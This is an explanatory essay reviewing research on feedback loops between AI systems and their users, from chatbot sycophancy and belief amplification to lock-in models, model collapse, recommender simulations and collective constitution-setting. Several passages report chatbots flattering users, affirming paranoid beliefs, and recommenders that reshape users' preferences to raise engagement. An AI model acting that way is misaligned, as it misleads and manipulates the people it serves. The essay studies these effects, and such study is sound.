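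The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments and the hardest to interpret. According to a preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody knew who had been at fault, so the harsh chatbot may have talked some participants into apologies they did not owe. The imagined disputes avoid part of this problem, since the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

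The results also suggest how the loop could sustain itself. People rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source somewhat more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. If users give similar ratings in real products and companies train on them, the next model will flatter more. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. However, they measured intentions after a single conversation and tested the 11 models between March and August 2025. Companies also have a reason to limit flattery, since it can embarrass them, as it did in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

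### Belief amplification in a single conversation

A longer conversation allows influence in both directions. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot tends to agree and to match the user's way of talking, so it treats the plot as plausible. The user takes this fluent, confident answer as outside confirmation and describes the plot with more certainty in the next message, and the chatbot then affirms it more strongly.

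The user may also come to believe that the chatbot is a friend who understands them. Human friends object, get bored or change the subject, but a user who dislikes how a chatbot responds can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. A user who comes to prefer the chatbot may see less of the people who would have questioned the suspicion. Dohnány and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for people who are already isolated, and for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

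They tested the mechanism with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee with some degree of paranoia who described a worrying event at work. Another copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, from feeding the paranoia to questioning it. The employee's paranoia raised the chatbot's, and the chatbot's raised the employee's. This shows that the gain in the earlier equation is above zero, but not that it exceeds 1. No human took part in the conversations, and the researchers had written the styles into the chatbot's instructions.

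Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar exchanges in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they call many aspects of their account speculative and do not know how common the pattern is. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that in a classic folie à deux, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. It adds that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from.

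The second objection is stronger than the first. The loop requires only that the chatbot's answers follow the user's lead, and Dohnány and colleagues use words such as "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand. But a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already developing psychosis, and the transcript would then look much the same as if the chatbot had caused the psychosis. The importance they give to friendship is also uncertain. In one study they cite, which used general knowledge questions, people's belief that a chatbot was intelligent predicted its influence on them better than any belief that it was conscious.

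### A model of lock-in

Millions of people who share a chatbot can influence one another through it without meeting. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a population may eventually settle on a false belief and ignore the evidence against it. To illustrate their model, suppose 100 people want to know how long a bus journey takes on average, and each times one journey a day. Traffic makes journey times vary, with a standard deviation of ten minutes.

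Each person first keeps a private average of their own timings. How much they should trust it depends on its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If one timing justifies a confidence of 1, ten timings justify a confidence of 10.

Every day each person also tells the chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are. The chatbot combines these reports and tells everyone the result. In the model, the chatbot also times one journey a day itself. The estimates people report already mix their private timings with what the chatbot said before, and nobody sees anyone else's private timings.

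Nobody takes these reports entirely at face value. A trust weight sets how much of the reported confidence counts. The chatbot's trust in each user is λ1, and each user's trust in the chatbot is λ2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the report, 1 means counting it in full, and 0.2 means counting a confidence of 50 as only 10. For 100 users, confidence then changes as follows:

user(t+1) = (t+1) + λ2·chatbot(t)

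chatbot(t+1) = (t+1) + 100·λ1·user(t)

Here t counts days, and the t+1 on the right is the number of timings the person or the chatbot has made so far, counting only their own. The estimates combine in the same way, each weighted by its confidence after the discount for trust.

This way of adding is correct only if every report contains only new evidence. Here, a journey that somebody times on Monday becomes part of the chatbot's estimate on Tuesday. On Wednesday the chatbot gives that estimate to all 100 people, who treat it as independent support and report it back. The same journey can be counted hundreds of times, even when everyone is honest and the arithmetic is right.

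Old confidence multiplies by 100·λ1·λ2 on each trip from the users to the chatbot and back. Qiu and colleagues write this product, the gain of the loop, as (N−1)λ1λ2, where N counts everyone including the chatbot (101 here). If the gain is at most 1, combined beliefs approach the truth. Above 1, recycled evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives. Qiu and colleagues also prove a general version for any network of people and machines that trust one another. It depends on the spectral radius of the table of trust weights, which is roughly the factor by which recycled confidence grows per round in the long run. In the bus example, the spectral radius is the square root of the gain, because each trip there and back takes two days.

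With both trust weights at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. Suppose a user's confidence settles at c times what their own timings support, and the chatbot's at b times. Then c = 1 + 0.05b and b = 1 + 5c, which gives c = 1.4. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and the weight of old evidence doubles each day on average.

| Days | Timings by one user | Timings by everyone | User's confidence, trust 0.05 | User's confidence, trust 0.2 |
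|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 505 | 6.0 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 13.0 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,020 | 27.0 | 1,048,567 |

The extra confidence in the low-trust case is justified. Users learn from the other 99 people but discount what they learn so heavily that they underestimate their own precision. Their estimates are about 1.9 times as precise as their own timings alone, while they claim only 1.4. In the high-trust case, by the tenth day each user is more confident than everyone's timings combined could warrant. By the twentieth day, timings from the first two days make up three quarters of each user's estimate, and timings from the last ten days make up about a thousandth.

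Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability that a user's combined belief approaches the truth is zero. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private average, but the proof concerns the combined belief, for which the result holds. The private average does approach the truth, since it contains only the user's own timings. In simulations, all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value, while the runs with a product of 0.9 approached the true value.

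But a false value may be only slightly wrong. In the high-trust example, users settle on an estimate with a typical error of less than one minute, according to the equations. A user who ignored the chatbot would need well over a hundred days of timings to do as well. The problem is that users become overconfident. By day 20, they would claim to know the average to within a second, and they would go on believing the old figure even if a new bus lane shortened the journey by ten minutes.

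The error is small because it comes from independent variations in traffic, which largely cancel out. If a strike had slowed every bus during the first two days, averaging over 100 people wouldn't have helped, and the error would have persisted. Lock-in is therefore most dangerous for errors that many people share from the start and for facts that later change. Moral and political beliefs often involve shared errors, but there is no test of them as clear as timing a bus with a stopwatch, so it is less obvious how the model applies to them.

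### How much depends on trust

The result depends on people treating the chatbot as an independent source, a crude assumption that may be close to how they behave. A user who knew how much of the chatbot's estimate was recycled could subtract that part, and the loop would do no harm. But nobody outside the company could easily work this out, and users may see no reason to try. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" even when it was echoing their own views.

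The number of users is a bigger difficulty, because the result depends on whether the chatbot's trust in each user falls as more people join. If it stays the same, lock-in looks almost certain for any popular chatbot. With a million users who each give the chatbot a trust of 0.2, the product exceeds 1 once the chatbot's trust in each user exceeds 0.000005. But Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust in each person tends to fall as the group grows, since a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot simply averages its users, so that their weights add up to 1, the product equals λ2 however many people take part, and stays below 1 as long as users trust the chatbot less than themselves.

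The question is therefore whether training treats a million users as a million separate sources of evidence or as one. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either trust weight from data. Developers collect far more ratings than they would need if each added no new information, which fits separate sources better, but they don't add up stated confidence as Qiu and colleagues do in their model.

The same formula applies to a single user in a long conversation with a chatbot. The product is then λ1·λ2, which can exceed 1 only if one side gives the other's view more weight than its own evidence. Sycophancy could cause this. If a chatbot gives the user's stated view six times the weight of its own evidence, and the user gives the chatbot a weight of 0.2, the product is 1.2. Giving every user a personal chatbot therefore wouldn't prevent lock-in, and might create millions of small echo chambers instead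 of a single large one.

The paper also extends the proof to trust weights that drift slowly, provided the product stays above 1. If the product falls below 1, the lock-in ends. Suppose that after day 20 in the bus example, a newspaper reports that the chatbot has been repeating its users' guesses, and both trust weights fall from 0.2 to 0.05. After another twenty days, the inherited confidence has shrunk to 1 from about a million, while each user has 40 timings of their own. In this model people never lose their private evidence, so their beliefs return to the truth once inherited confidence no longer outweighs it. However, users who feel certain have little reason to check their beliefs.

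Two other things could keep the product low: people check facts, and chatbots can learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues name both as open questions. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, and developers train chatbots on such tests. On these questions, a chatbot can ignore its users' opinions, which makes λ1, and therefore the product, 0. No such test exists for whether a falling population would be a good thing. The model also leaves out conversations between people, which might spread an error further or catch it early.

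### A hundred simulated believers

To study opinions instead of measurements, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, every copy consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had seen the group's opinions. The copy then stated its updated opinion in fewer than ten words. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

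On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position, near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two camps with an average opinion of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9. One agent first believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that staying on showed resilience and dedication, and the agent immediately adopted that view. The same pattern of convergence occurred across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

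The instructions explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert and told each agent how much to trust it. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, so it could not report that the group disagreed. Agents were also forbidden to call the issue complex and had to take an "unambiguous stance". A group given these instructions will probably move away from the middle even without the feedback loop. The agents received no news and never talked to one another. One model played every role, so its own leanings may have determined which side won. Comparison with a run in which the authority never learned from the agents would show how much the feedback added.

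The simulation shows that language models in this arrangement can turn disagreement into consensus without any new evidence. It does not show whether people do the same, and Qiu and colleagues' own test on real ChatGPT conversations gave mixed results.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Two related theories don't depend on anybody becoming too confident. The first is that models get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

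When each model learns from the output of the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a model learns the spread of people's heights from 100 examples, then generates 100 new ones for its successor. A sample that small often includes no unusually tall people, so the successor cannot learn about them. If each model fits a bell curve in the standard way, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average, leaving 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. A language model learns from far more data, but that data also contains far more rare facts that could be lost.

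The usual reply is that developers can keep the old data. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep all earlier data and add each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model, new output makes up only a tenth of the pool by the tenth generation, so its errors add only a hundredth as much as the first generation's. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, therefore levels off at about 1.64 times its initial level. Developers also filter their data, so a collapse as complete as the one in the experiment seems unlikely. Yet an archive from before chatbots cannot contain what people learn later. If people's new writing increasingly follows what chatbots told them, it won't be an independent source, even if it is labelled as human.

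The second theory, knowledge collapse, concerns what people know. In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, Andrew Peterson (2024) models people who can learn from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that mostly reproduces common ideas. Each person may reasonably choose the cheaper source, but the public as a whole then loses knowledge of unusual ideas. In the standard version of the model, a 20% discount on the AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. People can prevent this if they recognise the value of rare knowledge and keep seeking it out, like a doctor who still reads about unusual diseases.

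The economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors (2026) reach a similar result with a model in which AI gives good advice. When people work out a problem for themselves, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared general knowledge. A farmer who investigates a failed crop may find out something useful to the whole district. If an AI accurately diagnoses the problem, the farmer doesn't need to investigate, and other farmers learn nothing from the failure. If the advice is accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better advice can therefore help farmers this year but leave them all worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people discover make this collapse less likely.

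This argument is harder to dismiss than the argument about model collapse, because storing old data doesn't give anyone a reason to investigate new problems. It assumes that general knowledge comes only from human effort, and AlphaGo's new moves are a counterexample. The model also assumes that people sharply reduce their effort when advice improves, but the size of that reduction may differ between a hobby they enjoy and a task they would gladly hand over.

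## The view that people drive the loop and culture corrects it

Some researchers think critics overestimate the influence of feeds and chatbots. In their view, people look for most of what they find online, and imitation alone can produce runaway hits and political cliques. They also expect that if a culture becomes too uniform, people who want to stand out will do something different. Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Trento, has defended much of this position. In *Digital media and cultural evolution* (2026), he describes people as "generally wary learners" and argues that journalists and researchers have overstated the threat of online misinformation.

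### What people get out of posting

In the simplest version of the argument, people already want the content that the recommender supplies. Someone who distrusts vaccines searches for anti-vaccine videos, subscribes to the channels and clicks on the next video. The recommender learns the pattern and supplies more, but the person would have kept searching without it. In several studies of YouTube, viewers of extreme channels had mostly sought them out, which fits this account. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues fits it less well, since people wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the ones they would otherwise have seen.

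*The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) offers a version of this view that fits the audit better. It starts from what people gain by posting, and treats likes and shares as a kind of post. People use them to build a reputation, to show which side they are on, or just to join in. Sharing an article on hospital funding, for instance, makes a person look serious even if they didn't finish reading it. On the BBC's website, the most-read stories were about accidents and disasters, while the most-shared were about social welfare and about science and technology.

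Angry posts may therefore spread because people gain from being seen to attack the other side, whether or not anyone enjoys reading the attacks. Acerbi gives an example from universities, where women's papers get less attention on social media than men's. Women are substantially less likely than men of similar status and productivity to promote their own papers, so the gap may not be due only to prejudice among readers.

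This explains how people can react to posts they would rather not see. It doesn't show that the ranking system has no effect, and Acerbi grants that platforms reward whoever catches attention quickly. The political parties that complained about Facebook wanted votes both before and after it changed its ranking weights in 2018. If their goals stayed the same and they changed their posts because of the new weights, the ranking system still caused the change.

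### Hits without a learning system

People can amplify each other's choices without any machine learning. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which 14,341 participants could download songs by unknown bands from a website. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were each placed in one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same 48 songs and no downloads.

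The download counts widened the gap between hits and flops and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects were larger when the site also listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. One song ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a quite different group of participants.

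In a toy model, imitation alone can make one of two equally good songs much more popular than the other. Suppose each song starts with one download, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After 1,000 listeners, every possible split is equally likely, so half the time one song has more than three quarters of the downloads. If listeners ignored the counts, each song would nearly always end up with between 47% and 53%.

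On average, an early lead in this example neither grows nor fades, so the gain is exactly 1. Real listeners also have their own tastes. Suppose each listener is guided partly by taste and partly by the download counts, and a song is ahead by luck after 100 downloads. The table shows how many downloads it takes, on average, for its excess share to halve.

| Weight given to the counts | Weight given to own taste | Total downloads when the lead has halved |
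|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 200 |
| 50% | 50% | 400 |
| 80% | 20% | 3,200 |
| 90% | 10% | about 100,000 |
| 100% | 0% | never |

If people's own taste has any influence on their choices, it eventually determines what becomes popular, but this can take a long time. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up to MusicLab, tested this with false information. The researchers reversed the download counts that people saw, so that the least downloaded songs seemed to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, much as in Merton's story of the bank, although the very best songs recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

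MusicLab supports the claim that amplification doesn't need a learning system. But somebody had to decide to show the download counts and sort the list by them, and a list sorted by downloads is already a simple ranking system.

### A platform of simulated users

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) makes a similar argument about politics, using a simulated platform. GPT-4o mini played 500 users, whose age, party, religion and interests came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

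The users soon sorted themselves by party. Across five runs, about 92% of follows were between users in the same political group. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg trace all this to how reposts build the network. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and some follow the new accounts and see more of the same. To see whether a platform could interrupt this, they tried six changes, in a stronger form than a real company would probably accept.

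| Change to the platform | Most followers of any user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Partisan users gained influence |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | No measurable effect on party clusters |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, and slightly more links crossed party lines |
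| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | People followed and reposted more |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five were widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. No system learned anything, but half of the feed favoured engagement, so the paper is not quite right to describe the original problems as arising "in the absence of recommendation algorithms".

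The newest-first version is therefore a better test. Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same number and 1 means one person has them all. So ranking caused much of the concentration of attention. But the party clusters remained, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when nothing filters the rest.

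If the trouble comes from reposting and following, this simulation does not clear the platforms of responsibility, because companies designed those features and could redesign them. A defender of the platforms could cite it to argue that changing the ranking is futile, but Larooij and Törnberg conclude that platforms may need a more fundamental change than a new ranking formula.

It is also unclear how closely simulated users behave like people. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may be more predictable than a real voter, who might follow a political opponent because they went to school together. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, but they may share the first model's stereotypes.

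Another simulation had more encouraging results for changes to ranking. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from X. Moving verified news to prominent positions raised engagement with news more than adding news or attaching celebrities to it. The researchers checked only the effect of adding news against a study of real people, and the two agreed in direction. Getting people to react to news at the top of a feed is much easier than persuading them to follow their political opponents.

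### How culture pushes back

People often change what they pass on. Acerbi cites a study of Facebook from 2009 to 2011, when the site had no share button and users had to copy and paste. One message, which said that nobody should die because they cannot afford health care, appeared word for word more than 470,000 times. But across all the messages in the study, about 11% of copies differed from the original. Some users turned the health care message into a joke about people who cannot afford beer, and others into a complaint about government taxes and spending.

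Acerbi is similarly hopeful about AI. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more alike?"), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Liu (2026) summarises a September 2026 Nature feature on homogenisation. In it, Acerbi compares AI with globalisation, during which the number of languages has fallen but new small cultures have kept appearing. The article attributes this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive, which is especially strong when they fear others will mistake their writing for a machine's. More and more people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

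Such a reaction weakens the loop, because a style becomes less attractive as it spreads. But people can only avoid patterns they notice, and few writers who have learned that a certain word is suspicious also know whether their sentences vary as much in complexity as other people's. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) reports that chatbot rewriting reduced differences in complexity between texts by 21 to 50%. According to Scimex's summary of the same research, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared and fell further after chatbot use increased.

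Although the rewritten texts kept their core content, other research suggests that AI affects more than style. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies of creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant fall in the diversity of meanings. They told PsyPost that there is preliminary evidence that the effect continues after people stop using the AI.

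People's wish to be distinctive probably protects their beliefs less well than their style. In one experiment that Liu describes, researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and the effect on their opinions was still detectable weeks later. Somebody who edits a chatbot's draft may delete the phrases that sound artificial but keep the argument, because an opinion doesn't show that it came from a chatbot.

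Acerbi's own theory suggests another difficulty. People who post to show which group they belong to want to differ from outsiders but also want insiders to recognise them. These motives could keep two political parties far apart while the members of each become more alike. They also give people a reason to keep a false belief if it has come to signal membership of their group.

Corrections can also come too late. Suppose people take two years to tire of a chatbot's favourite phrases, and a new model with new habits appears every six months. People would always be avoiding the phrases of four models ago. The delay is harmless for turns of phrase, but a false rumour about a candidate can decide an election before people tire of it. Corrections may also become harder to start. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing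 them around the world and shaping the text used to train later models, though it treats their effect on cultural diversity as an open question.

### Earlier alarms

Sceptics also point out that people have feared new media before. *Mediaphobia*, Cashmore's timeline of such fears, quotes the historian Michèle Martin on women who were forbidden to use the telephone because others saw it as a moral danger. According to Bizzotto's (2026) review, Acerbi's book *Technopanic* compares present worries with those about radio and television. One of the book's examples is the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, about a Martian invasion, which supposedly caused panic across the United States. Media historians have since called the panic a myth.

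Another question in the book is why online echo chambers cause such alarm when people routinely seek out like-minded company offline. Acerbi and Sacha Altay found that the best predictor of the danger people see in misinformation was their belief that others are more easily fooled than they are. This is a good reason to distrust the strength of public alarm as a measure of the danger, but it has less bearing on experiments that measure how a feed or chatbot affects its users.

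The historical comparison has its own weaknesses. People usually call an alarm a panic only after it has proved wrong, so a list of past panics cannot show how often alarms are right. "People adapted" can mean that the culture changed to suit the new medium, which is what many critics had predicted. Brinkmann and colleagues, including Acerbi, list the printing press among the causes of major shifts in European culture between 1300 and 1600. Adaptation can also be slow. Cashmore says the telephone scare lasted from the 1880s to the 1920s.

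A telephone did not suggest what to say next, and a radio play was the same for every listener. Bizzotto notes that *Technopanic* treats misinformation mainly as general media content and leaves out misinformation that people tailor to a particular audience, such as an online health community. That omission matters more for chatbots because they tailor every answer to the user.

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly described images in words and generated new images from the descriptions. The images converged on bland stock pictures, although nobody retrained the systems or added data. The article acknowledges that most people don't use AI this way. They may pick the oddest of several pictures or ask for a stranger one, so the experiment is better evidence about AI systems running on their own than about a culture in which people keep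 choosing the pictures.

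## The view that no system is neutral, so the question is who steers

A fourth group of critics thinks that every feed and chatbot, however accurate or well-meant, changes what its users want. Giving people what they want therefore cannot settle what the system's objective should be, because what they want depends partly on what the system has already given them. These critics ask who steers that change and towards which values.

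### An honest recommender still changes its user

Suppose Gail likes archery, ukulele covers of video-game music and craft projects. A video site learns these interests perfectly and recommends good videos about each, without using any tricks to hold her attention. Three months later, Gail has joined an archery club, is training for a tournament and can't stand the ukulele. The site can keep recommending videos about her original interests, which no longer suit her, or it can follow her new interests, which its own recommendations helped to create.

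Random recommendations would not make a system neutral, since they also changed users' tastes in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. Greater accuracy would not make it neutral either. If a parole board adopted a model that predicted reoffending without any racial bias, the public might trust the board more and become more confident that the prisoners it refused were dangerous. The model would still change attitudes to punishment, as a biased one would.

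The argument is sound, but it can be taken too far. If every influence on a person's tastes counts as steering, a public library steers too, and the word no longer distinguishes an archery video from propaganda. Systems differ in how much they influence people, whether people know about the influence and how easily they can leave. A newest-first feed isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most often, but nobody has tuned it to keep Gail in particular watching.

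### Which Gail should the site serve?

Most methods for training AI to serve people assume that each person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the person wants it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change. If no way of behaving is best by all the reward functions the person might come to have, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous, and the mathematics doesn't settle what the system should do.

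Suppose the site can choose between two policies. It can show Gail new videos from the channels she already follows, which leaves her tastes as they would be without a recommender. Or it can fill her page with archery videos, which turns her into an enthusiast after a month. The table gives invented scores out of ten for a month of each policy, from three points of view.

| Who is judging | Usual channels | Archery |
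|---|---|---|
| Gail at the start | 6 | 3 |
| Gail as an enthusiast | 2 | 8 |
| Gail on reflection, after a week away from the site | 5 | 7 |

Over three months, six of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results:

| Rule | Usual channels | Archery | Policy it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gail judges each month as she is at the time | 18 | 19 | Archery |
| Gail judges everything as she is at the end | 18 | 24 | Archery |
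| Gail judges everything as she was at the start | 18 | 9 | Usual channels |
| Only the coming month counts | 6 | 3 | Usual channels |
| Gail judges everything on reflection | 15 | 21 | Archery |
| No version of Gail may do worse than without the site | Allowed | Forbidden | Usual channels |

The first rule resembles training a recommender for long-run engagement. Changing Gail lowers the score by three points in the first month and raises it by two in every later month, so the total effect is positive from the third month on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases. If the changed person's average score can be kept higher than the unchanged person's, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, whatever it is. The second rule is even more permissive, because it doesn't count Gail's early annoyance. Training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since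 raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Judging a system by what users wanted at the start can trap them, even though it looks safer. If a user already believes in conspiracies, a system that serves their original preferences will keep reinforcing the belief. It can also push people into lives they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. Designing a system to plan only one step ahead prevents some manipulation but encourages clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

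The researchers themselves propose the last rule in the table. It protects every version of the person, but in many situations the only policy it allows is to do nothing. In Gail's case, it forbids a hobby that she is glad of on reflection.

If the example used conspiracy videos instead of archery, with the first two rows of scores unchanged, most people would want a different answer, although Gail's earlier and later selves would disagree exactly as before. Only the reflective scores would change, and the site can't determine those from clicks. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that a new story about the same numbers could make an objectionable influence seem desirable. Each of the eight rules they tested either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

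Their model also leaves out how a change came about. Gail might be glad she came to like archery and still resent the site for hiding everything else to get her interested. Carroll and colleagues concede that their reward functions can't score this directly. Yet people usually judge whether a change of mind was legitimate by asking whether the person knew what was going on, heard reasons and could have refused.

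### Reflection, and agreement between opponents

One answer is to serve the preferences that people endorse on reflection. Even a quick question about what people want can be a better guide than their clicks. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference produced a less angry feed, though it leaned towards the reader's own side. But the feedback loop has already influenced people by the time they reflect. A committed conspiracy theorist who thinks hard about it may sincerely ask for more conspiracy videos, and retraining the system on that answer would only confirm their beliefs.

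A platform could ask people before they start using a feed, while they use it and after a break, and act only where the answers agree. This would work well for habits that people regret at every stage, such as scrolling until two in the morning, but badly for political and religious convictions, where the answers are most likely to differ.

Another answer is bridging, which favours content that people from opposing groups both approve of. This makes it harder for one camp to use the system against another, and the company doesn't have to decide who is right. But opponents can agree on something false or unjust. In the United States of 1850, a feed that required approval from both North and South would have suppressed the case for abolishing slavery. The results also depend on which groups someone chooses to count.

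### Letting the public choose

People can also debate a system's objective and choose it together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American patients, experts and advocates spent twenty years remaking the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried a faster method. Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles for choosing between possible answers. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose their own principles and vote on them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

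A statistical method then sorted the voters into two groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agrees.

The multiplication makes this method much stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it is a kind of majority rule. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so a statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller would have about 72% support overall, yet it would score only 0.29 and fail. The objection applies better to the sorting. A minority gets this protection only if the method identifies it as a group, which will not happen if it votes like everyone else on most questions.

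About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined more often when asked for political opinions. The participants had asked for impartiality, which strictly speaking no system can provide, and got a policy about when to answer and when to decline.

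The researchers made many choices that shaped the result, including excluding people who had never heard of generative AI, writing 21 opening statements to show the kind of statement they wanted, and setting the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. More importantly, nobody voted on what the model should do when two principles conflict, such as when the honest answer is unkind. People disagree about such cases, though few object to a chatbot being kind and honest, and the experiment left them to the model.

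OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the company's existing rules for its models. OpenAI changed some rules where respondents disagreed. The survey let the public comment on a company's draft, which is worthwhile but gives them much less power than public control would.

### A machine that drafts agreements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that collects written opinions and criticism from people as well as votes. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible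 group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. The participants rank these, criticise the top-ranked one and then rank revised versions of it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were amateurs working for a bonus. Groups became less evenly divided, as the gap between the shares on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points. In one sample, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

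Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

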